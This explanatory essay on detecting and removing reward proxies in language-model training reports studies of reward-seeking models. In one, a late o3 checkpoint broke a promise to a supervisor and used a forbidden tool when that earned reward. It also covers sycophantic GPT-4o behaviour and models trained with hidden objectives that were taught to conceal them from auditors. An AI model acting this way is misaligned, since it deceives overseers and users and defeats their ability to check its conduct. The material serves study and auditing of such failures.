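In a later essay, Turner withdrew the original essay's assumption that a model early in training would have no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that reliably prefers reward to completing its task. The later essay cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude had opportunities to alter its own reward function and did so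 in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Turner also warns that a model's written reasoning cannot establish whether the model desires reward. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" might desire reward, but it might also loosely mean "to do this well" or be repeating a phrase it learned from texts about AI.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about their grader, the process that scores their outputs, and measured whether the models' behaviour changed too. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on these beliefs.

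To instil a belief, the researchers trained a model on thousands of artificial articles, memos and other documents that treated the belief as true. One such belief was that the grader gives higher scores to Python code with double quotation marks. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models behaved, so the model had no example to imitate. Putting the same claim in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested.

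A single belief would not have been enough. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks might infer that users like them too, and adopt them to please users. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a feature $f$ and that users prefer its opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measures the gap between the two copies in log-odds:

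$$\text{gap}=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

$R_1$ is how often feature $f$ appears in code from the copy that believes the grader prefers it, and $R_2$ is how often it appears in code from the other copy. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law.

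The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference, then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

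On average, the checkpoints sided with the grader more as training went on. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to every party. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then faced a task that it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

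| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The late checkpoint broke its promise almost as often before reading any documents as when it believed that the grader rewarded completion. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended on believing that honesty would earn reward. The result was similar in a task that pressured the model to falsify a report.

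Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known preferences. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on tests when Redwood Research, a safety research group, trained it on coding tasks. On one feature of style, this model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

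The evidence that reward-seeking grew during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The method may miss reward-seeking if a model does not recall the documents while it works, and training on the documents may change a model in other ways. The method also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose. The results make it harder to assume that training strengthens only habits unrelated to the grader, but they do not refute Turner's prediction, which concerns models that would choose reward even without completing the task.

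A developer could adapt this test for a summariser by teaching one copy that graders reward rough notes while users want polished prose, and teaching the other the reverse. If the model wrote smoothly from habit, both copies would do so and the gap between them would be near zero, even if they misrepresented every awkward source. A small gap therefore does not rule out a fluency proxy, and the developer would still need the diagnostic set to find one.

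## Finding a proxy that nobody thought to test for

A controlled edit or a diagnostic set can test only for a proxy that someone has already named. Few developers would have listed "conduct" for the translator that Pang and colleagues trained, or "thoghtwise" for the Reddit summariser. To find such a proxy, developers can trace an odd pattern in the outputs back to the reward, or search automatically for features that predict approval. Researchers test how well such searches work by planting proxies in models and asking auditors to find them.

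### Tracing a verbal tic to its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found an unexpected proxy in ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, but staff and users noticed an even larger increase with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

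OpenAI then looked at where the word appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" one came with instructions to use language playfully. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions could explain part of the difference. But the word had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was strengthening the habit.

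ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI took outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared them with outputs for the same task that did not. For reward signal $k$ and dataset $d$, such a comparison amounts to

$$U_{k,d}=\bar r_k(\text{with the word})-\bar r_k(\text{without the word})$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the average score. If a signal had no connection with the word, $U$ should be positive in about half of the datasets. For the signal that encouraged the Nerdy personality, it was positive in 76.2% of them.

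This comparison was good evidence about which reward to investigate, but it did not isolate the effect of the word "goblin". A response that mentions a goblin may be more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. Replacing the creature with an ordinary noun and rescoring the response would show how much the word itself changed the score.

The Nerdy reward applied only to training examples with the Nerdy instructions. Yet as creature words became more common in those examples, they increased by nearly the same proportion in examples without the instructions. Both kinds of output come from the same network, so a change in one can carry over to the other. To use invented numbers, if a creature word appeared in 1% of Nerdy responses and 0.01% of other responses, tripling its odds everywhere would raise those shares to about 3% and 0.03%. A developer who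 looked only at responses without the Nerdy instructions would find a rare habit but no reward that explained it.

The habit could also spread through recycled training data. Developers often fine-tune a model on outputs from earlier training, so a tic that earns reward can end up in the examples the next model imitates. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

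OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions. The increase fits the recycling explanation, but other differences between the two models may have contributed.

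The investigation was possible because software can count a word. A fluent summariser might similarly overuse a phrase that software can count, such as "as a result" between events that the post only lists. A developer could count the phrase in summaries from before and after training, and compare the scores of summaries with and without it. Careful readers could then check whether the posts support the causal claims.

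### A known risk that no test covered

Some proxies can't be identified by a particular word in the model's output. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

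A proxy can appear in this way even if no single reward signal changes. In an invented example, the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and user ratings add 1.5. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, flattery changes the total reward by $-0.8+0.3=-0.5$ points. If each has 50%, the change is $-0.5+0.75=+0.25$, and training begins to encourage flattery. Developers therefore need to test the combined reward as well as each part of it.

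Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But trials of this kind rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to the reward, so a preference for agreeable answers would have raised both the reward and the test result. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

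People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The company has since added one and committed to blocking a release over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good. Its account of the causes is an early assessment of several changes made at once. User ratings probably contributed, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

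The testers' unease was the best warning OpenAI had before the launch. Developers of a summariser could have a few people read many summaries next to the original posts, without giving them a checklist. If the readers say the stories seem suspiciously tidy, the developers can test that impression with a controlled edit.

### Generating and testing candidate features

Software can also look for proxies before anyone notices a habit in a model. Movva and colleagues' method for describing preference data looks for patterns in a dataset, but a model trained on that dataset may not use them. *UNMASK*, from August 2026, adds a test of whether a trained classifier uses the patterns.

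In the discovery stage, GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, so a computer can check every example. For a set of summaries, one pattern might be "the last character is a question mark". Further steps repair faulty code and merge near-duplicates. The method then calculates an odds ratio for each pattern and label:

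$$\text{OR}=\frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}}$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of examples with both the pattern and the label, $n_{00}$ the number with neither, $n_{10}$ the number with only the pattern, and $n_{01}$ the number with only the label. A ratio of 1 means the pattern and the label are unrelated. A pattern passes if its ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant in each of two separate parts of the data. A correction for the number of patterns tested reduces the risk of chance findings.

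On MNLI, the training set behind the word-overlap failures described earlier, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. The repairs and merging left 172, and the method selected ten of those that passed the statistical tests. The ten included word overlap and negation, the two shortcuts researchers had already found by hand.

The causal stage starts with examples in which the pattern is present but points to the wrong label, and checks whether the model follows it more often than it should. A language model then edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second language model checks the edits. For each edited example, the method measures

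$$\Delta p=p(y\mid x^{\text{edited}})-p(y\mid x)$$

where $y$ is the label that the pattern predicts. The method counts a pattern as a shortcut if removing it lowers this probability by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining, relied on six. Removing word overlap lowered BERT's probability for the associated label by 11 to 15 points. Both models had trained on the same data, so inspecting the data alone could not have shown that RoBERTa ignored three of the shortcuts BERT used.

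The pattern that failed on both models had the highest odds ratio, about 10. *UNMASK* takes this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. But the average drop was 7.4 points, more than for some patterns that passed, and only 27 examples were usable, too few to establish whether the models use the pattern. The edits also remove several patterns at once when they occur together, so the measured drop may overstate the effect of any one of them.

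The researchers also ran the discovery stage on RewardBench 2, the benchmark for reward models, and tested whether the patterns held up in separate data. Some of the patterns they found were:

| Part of the benchmark | Pattern | More common among | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase after a request for personal information | Preferred responses | 161 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred responses | 22.7 |
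| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected responses | 6.4 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred responses | 2.8 |
| Ties | Response much longer than the prompt | Rejected responses | 2.0 |

In the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate patterns passed.

These are correlations in the benchmark, because the researchers did not run the causal stage on any reward model. Two of the rows don't fit well with their description of the results as recovering known reward-model biases. Declining to reveal personal information is usually the right response, so the largest odds ratio probably reflects the intended task. Long responses in this benchmark tend to be the rejected ones, whereas the reward models that Singhal and colleagues studied gave higher scores to longer ones. A reward model that penalised length would gain points in the Focus part. This is a concern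 because Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models were biased against long correct answers.

A line of code can count words or find headings, but it can't detect whether a summary is smooth or false. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose biases in ordinary language and refine them repeatedly. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours responses with redundant spacing, a bias few people would have thought to test for. It also often favours responses with hallucinated content, which is much closer to the fluent summariser's error.

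### Sparse autoencoders on reward models

Another approach is to look inside the reward model. As a language model reads a text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because each concept is spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder, the type of network that Movva and colleagues applied to preference data, can re-describe these activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set:

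$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations and $z$ the list of feature strengths. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ so that the reconstruction $\hat h$ is as close as possible to $h$. Because only a few features can be active at a time, many of them come to represent something a person can recognise.

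Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of such features:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i z_i$$

They trained the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of general text, using activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 models. The larger version has 65,536 features, with at most 192 active at once. They then trained the weights $w_i$ on ordinary preference data. GPT-4o labeled features by reading the texts that activated them and writing descriptions. One feature with a positive weight responded to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect.

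A developer can use this to break down a puzzling score. In the two-by-two example, the fluent false summary of the brother's debt scored 0.9 points higher than the clumsy true one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature described as "complete, polished sentences" has a weight of 0.8 and is stronger by 2 in the false summary, which adds 1.6 points. A feature described as "matches the post" has a weight of 0.7 and is weaker by 1, which removes 0.7 points and leaves the 0.9-point gap. The developer could also rank all the features by their effect on the scores and look for influential ones unrelated to the task.

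The descriptions could be wrong, so the researchers also changed the weights of some features described as safety-related. This substantially shifted scores on the target dataset and had little effect on the original one, as would be expected if the features were related to safety.

Developers can also look for proxies without naming them in advance by applying an autoencoder to an existing reward model. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers changed pairs of responses in ways meant to preserve which one was better, looked for cases where the reward model reversed its preference, and found the features that had changed most. One of their methods locates the words to which the score is most sensitive and has GPT-4o rephrase them, repeating until the preference flips.

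In another test, they added a sentence calling the worse answer helpful and safe, and a warning that the better answer might be misleading. This test is less convincing than a paraphrase, because a reader could reasonably think less of an answer that comes with such a warning.

The autoencoder's features distinguished the flipped pairs from ordinary pairs much better than the raw activations did. Suppressing the features that the changes had activated most led the reward model to make far fewer wrong choices. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the reward model had relied on those features.

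### Features that track something else

A feature can separate good outputs from bad ones without representing the quality that makes them good. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 pieces of reasoning that had earned high rewards and 1,000 that had earned low ones. They trained an autoencoder on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, as it processed these texts. Across all 16,384 features, the two groups did not separate, scoring 0.005 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. When the researchers selected the features that best distinguished the groups, the score rose to 0.79.

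These features may not represent good reasoning, because the high-reward answers also differed from the low-reward ones in format and length. Nearly all the high-reward answers (99%) had a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones, and the typical high-reward answer was more than twice as long. To see how much such differences mattered, the researchers trained simple classifiers and measured how often each ranked a random high-reward answer above a random low-reward one.

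| Information available to the classifier | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases of the answer | 84% |
| The same, without numbers or formatting cues | 83% |
| Length, finished reasoning and a boxed answer | 70% |
| Length alone | 60% |

Guessing would score 50%. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete. The 70% result supports this, though with an uncertainty of plus or minus 20 points. The second row counts against their conclusion, because removing the numbers and formatting cues hardly affected the word-based classifier. Vocabulary must therefore carry other information about the reward, which may or may not involve reasoning. It is safer to conclude that simple properties of the text explain much of the separation.

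The researchers also ran the analysis with an autoencoder that someone else had trained on general text, and it did not separate the groups even after they selected its best features. They therefore attribute the 0.79 to fitting the autoencoder and choosing the features on the same 2,000 answers.

A summariser could produce a similar false lead. If most false summaries in a sample were also short, a feature that seemed to represent faithfulness might only track length. The developer should check that the feature still responds to a false statement when the faithful and false summaries have the same length and style. The same problem affects linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input.

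### Auditing a model with planted biases

When a search of a real model finds nothing, the developers don't know whether the search failed or there was nothing to find. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) removed this uncertainty in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by training a language model to have a flaw they already knew about. They trained it on documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) lists examples of these biases. In one, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. In others, they reward giving the atomic number after the name of any chemical element, or assuring the reader that mathematics can be difficult.

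The model also exploited biases it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. This fitted a general objective of doing whatever reward models favour, and showed that the model had learned more than a set of separate habits. A final round of training taught it to hide this objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted. The three that had its weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, did not find it. Because only one team lacked full access, the result doesn't prove that access made the difference.

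The successful teams searched the training data, examined the model's features with sparse autoencoders, and tried prompts that might get the model to reveal its objective. One useful technique was to have the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. The model had learned to conceal its objective as the assistant, but it could reveal more when writing as someone else.

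Other researchers have since tested new methods on the same challenge. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools also uncovered the hidden goal. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public version of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports a 0% detection rate for standard techniques on this challenge. That figure is hard to reconcile with the success of three teams, unless it covers only questioning the model and reading its outputs.

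Kocher and colleagues tested a simple method on the public version. They gave the audited model and its starting model the same web text and compared what each predicted next. For each possible token $v$ after a stretch of text $x$, they calculated

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{after}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

where $\ell^v$ is the score that a model gives the token before it converts its scores into probabilities. At every position, they listed the tokens whose scores had risen most, and then counted which tokens appeared on the most lists. They recommend using about 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each, and lists of 100 tokens.

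The most frequent tokens included "chocolate", "atomic" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of the biases. The frequent tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases, although the web text had nothing to do with any of them. Spanish text produced names of colours, which matched a bias about Spanish answers, so the choice of text affects what the method can find.

An auditor who sees "chocolate" on the list of tokens still has to work out that the model adds it to recipes. The researchers had an easier task because they could compare the tokens with a list of the model's biases. For a summariser, the method might well have revealed a tic such as "stubbornly" before anyone read a summary. A preference for fluency would be harder to detect, since it slightly raises the probability of many ordinary words.

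### Are planted proxies easier to find?

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and deference to users who are wrong, each in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, for a total of 56 models. Half of the models learned the behaviour from documents that described it, as in the study by Marks and colleagues, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using one method for half of each group and a more effective method for the other half.

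An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages written by the model as the user | 53.2% |
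| Chat, plus many replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus internal changes meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, another language model generated the varied prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator rarely used them well.

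Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, though they helped in some cases. On one set of models that opposed AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16. On a model that cheated on programming tests, they revealed relevant features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator didn't recognise what these meant and failed to guess the behaviour.

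Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. The planted-bias model of Marks and colleagues also learned about its biases from documents, so results on it may overstate how often an investigation would succeed in other cases.

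There is a more general reason to expect planted behaviours to be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, while a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Mixing unrelated text into training makes these traces fainter. Kocher and colleagues found that their method still worked when unrelated text outweighed the planted material two to one, but ordinary training on feedback covers far more subjects than their mixture did.

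Planted behaviours may be harder to find in one respect, because the researchers trained these models to hide what they had learned, whereas ChatGPT used "goblin" openly. But the auditors of these models know there is something to look for, unlike the developers of an ordinary summariser.

Developers could make the exercise more realistic by planting a proxy in the feedback instead of in documents. *From Lists to Emojis* changed a reward model's preferences for bold text and lists with only a few hundred biased comparisons. One team could add a similar number of comparisons in which a fluent false summary wins, train the summariser as usual, and ask another team to find out what is wrong with it. The second team should also examine a summariser trained without the added comparisons, and not be told which is which, so that false alarms can be measured too.

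## Removing a proxy and checking that another has not replaced it

Developers can try to remove a proxy by changing the training data, the reward model or the policy, but any of these repairs can leave the policy able to exploit another proxy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that spurious features tend to be correlated, so removing the reward for one can push the policy towards the others. A summariser that no longer earns extra reward for fluency might start copying instead.

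### Adding pairs in which the proxy loses

The most direct fix is to collect more comparisons in which the proxy and the task conflict. Suppose we add 600 conflicting pairs to the 1,000 invented comparisons from earlier, and careful readers pick the faithful summary in 95% of the new pairs. Readers have now preferred the faithful summary in 690 of the 800 conflicting pairs. The reward model's bonus for fluency falls from 1.27 points to about 0.55, and its bonus for faithfulness rises from 1.67 to about 2.39.

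The new pairs can come from the current policy, whose outputs contain the errors that training has encouraged. The main drawback is that the labels go out of date, because a policy trained on the new reward will write different summaries, which may need another round of labelling. The labels also help only if the judges check the summaries against the post.

Edited pairs are easier to produce, since a language model can write clumsy true summaries and fluent false ones in bulk. But if every clumsy summary in the new data is true, the reward model can learn that clumsiness is a sign of truth, so developers should also add clumsy false summaries. A method called RRM, which Lamparth and colleagues discuss, needs no editing. It pairs each prompt with responses written for other prompts and counts those responses as the losers. This would teach a summariser's reward model to use the post, although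 it could usually pick the winner by matching the topic alone.

### Ties that teach indifference

Developers can also add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in the spurious feature, and label each response the winner half the time. Among the ties, the feature then has no average advantage, and it can't correlate with quality because quality does not vary. Ties therefore avoid both causes of spurious learning that Moya, Semendinger and colleagues identified in their theory of preference training.

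If 1,000 ties between equally faithful summaries that differ in fluency were added to the original 1,000 invented pairs, the fluency bonus would fall from 1.27 to about 0.34. The faithfulness bonus would rise slightly, to about 1.82. When one summary is faithful and the other is fluent, the faithful one's lead would grow from 0.41 points to about 1.5, even though no more pairs of that kind had been labelled.

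Some ties teach more than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues calculate how training on one tie changes a simple policy's weights. If the policy's implicit reward for one response exceeds its reward for the other by $m$, the tie changes the weights along the difference $d$ between the two responses' spurious features, with a force of

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d$$

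The force is zero when $m=0$, because the policy is already indifferent. At $m=2$ it is about three times as strong as at $m=0.5$. Training on a tie can increase overall reliance on spurious features, because the remaining comparisons then shift the other weights. Calculating the exact effect takes a lot of compute for a language model, so the researchers propose keeping the ties with the largest gaps in implicit reward instead.

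They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two artificial tasks. In one, the model recommended hotels. A hotel's quality depended on price, distance and star rating, but seven other details, such as the age of the building, correlated positively with quality in training and negatively in the test. In the other, the safer of two responses was always better, and it usually contained more emojis than the other response in training and fewer in the test.

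| Training data | Accuracy on hotels | Accuracy on emojis |
|---|---|---|
| With 500 ties chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| With the 500 ties that had the largest gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |

The advantage disappears as the selection approaches the whole pool of ties. Moya and colleagues also knew exactly which features were spurious and could change them without affecting quality. They leave open how to construct reliable ties from natural preference data.

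Fluency is a difficult case because a clear summary is easier to use than a clumsy one. If the two are labeled a tie, the reward model learns to give clarity no weight. Developers who want fluency to count a little could ask readers to choose between two summaries already confirmed as accurate, instead of assigning the winner at random.

### Giving suspicious pairs less weight

A developer can also keep the original data and reduce the influence of pairs that seem to teach a shortcut. This is the approach of Liu and colleagues in DynaCF. As training proceeds, they repeat their test of stripping surface features from the preferred response, but they do not train on the edited response. Each original pair receives the weight

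$$w=\max(0.1,\;1-s)$$

where $s$ is the average change in the preferred response's lead, plus a penalty for each edit that reverses the preference. A pair whose ranking depends heavily on surface features can lose up to 90% of its weight.

On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model with four billion parameters, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with eight billion. Accuracy on easy pairs hardly changed. These are real improvements, but guessing would score 50%. Calculating the weights only once, before training, reduced accuracy on the hard pairs to 38.5%, presumably because the reward model had not yet learned the shortcuts the weights were meant to detect. Updating the weights during training requires scoring the edited responses repeatedly.

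The method can also discard useful evidence. The two fluent summaries in the invented two-by-two example are good training data because both read well and only one is true. But making the true summary clumsy reduces its lead by 1.6 points, which reverses the preference, so the pair gets the minimum weight. This happens because the method edits only the preferred response, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation.

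### Training a reward model to ignore named features

Other repairs change how the reward model learns. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, add two terms to the usual loss. For a single pair, their method, PRISM, amounts to minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta r-\lambda_1K\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j\rho_j^2$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the preferred response's score minus the other response's score, and $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the score and shortcut feature $j$ across a batch of responses. $K$ measures how similar the two responses' shortcut features are, from 0 to 1. When they are similar, the reward model needs a larger score difference to achieve the same loss, so it learns slightly more from pairs where a shortcut can't be used to identify the preferred response. The last term penalises any correlation between the score and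 the listed features.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.7% for a standard reward model to 87.8%. On RM-Bench, the correlations of the model's reward with length, tone and sycophancy fell almost to zero. Accuracy on the benchmark's hard pairs was still only 46.9%, so removing the correlations did not make the reward model good at judging quality when style was misleading.

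Developers have to list the features in advance, and listing the wrong ones could do harm. Ye and colleagues measured length and vocabulary with simple rules and had GPT-4o score other features, including sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Forcing a reward to be unrelated to helpfulness, for example, would remove much of what it should measure. Someone developing a summariser would face the same problem with fluency, which often accompanies accuracy.

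*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to remove proxies without needing a list of them. The reward model splits its internal representation of a response into two parts and uses only one to compute the score. Training fits a second predictor to people's choices using the other part, and changes the representation to make that predictor fail. A third component must reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so that the part not used for the score retains the information irrelevant to it. The paper reports more accurate reward models, better policies and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy in mathematics and dialogue.

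This method may be unable to remove a strong proxy. If fluency helps predict the labellers' choices, the training objective pushes it out of the part that must not predict them and rewards its use in the part that determines the score. The method could filter out features that carry little information about the choices. But when labellers themselves favour fluency, the labels can't be used to distinguish it from a good reason for choosing a response.

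### Removing a direction from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues repair a reward model without retraining it. To remove a bias towards length, they take the reward model's activations for long and short versions of correct answers and subtract the average of one group from the average of the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction $p$ that represents length. They then remove that direction from the activations $h$ of every response just before the model calculates its score:

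$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

The product $p^\top h$ measures how strongly the response has the feature, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to remove. For example, if $h=(3,4)$ and $p=(1,0)$, removing all of it ($\alpha=1$) leaves $(0,4)$. In most reward models the score is a weighted sum of the activations, $w^\top h$, so removal changes it by $-\alpha(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. This acts as a penalty on the feature if the reward model rewards it, and as a bonus if the reward model penalises it. The same method can therefore correct both older reward models that reward long answers and newer ones that penalise them.

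The correction greatly reduced the biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty. It also reduced position bias, a preference for answers in certain places in a list, in three of the five reward models. When the researchers removed all three biases together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Their statistical test ruled out a loss of five points or more, but not a smaller one. When the length-corrected reward models chose the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

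The method did not work well on two biases. Removing a direction for agreement with the user reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, but it also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks. Fein and colleagues conclude that the direction also carries useful information. They expect the same difficulty with reward models' preferences for the writing styles of particular language models, which depend on the prompt and are mixed up with content.

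Even when a bias can be removed, its direction can also encode something useful. The researchers also tested whether reward models preferred statements of high confidence after correct answers and low confidence after wrong ones. Removing the directions for confidence raised the correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model, but full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

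For the summariser, a developer would calculate the direction from fluent and clumsy versions of the same facts. It is an open question whether fluency would behave like length or like agreement. The two-by-two test can help answer it, because a good correction should shrink the gap between fluent and clumsy summaries while keeping the gap between true and false ones.

### Penalties on the policy

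The KL penalty can be applied without identifying the proxy, but it limits every departure from the starting model, including improvements. In the earlier example of a small bonus, doubling $\beta$ would hold the favoured feature's share of outputs to 11% instead of 60%. It would also halve the effect of every real difference in quality on the log-odds, so the proxy's influence relative to that of quality would not change.

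A length penalty targets one feature by subtracting points for each token:

$$\tilde R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

Here $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per 100 tokens. The penalty takes little compute and reliably shortens answers, but it may do so by removing something valuable.

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against a leading open reward model. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated each setting four times.

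| Measure after training | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. A model trained without the penalty kept its original accuracy and confidence, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

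The researchers think the policy shifted from length to confident tone, another feature that reward models score highly. Dropping a hedge also saves tokens. The results fit this explanation but do not establish it. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points, and shorter answers may have left the model less room for reasoning. The experiment also covers only one small policy and one reward model.

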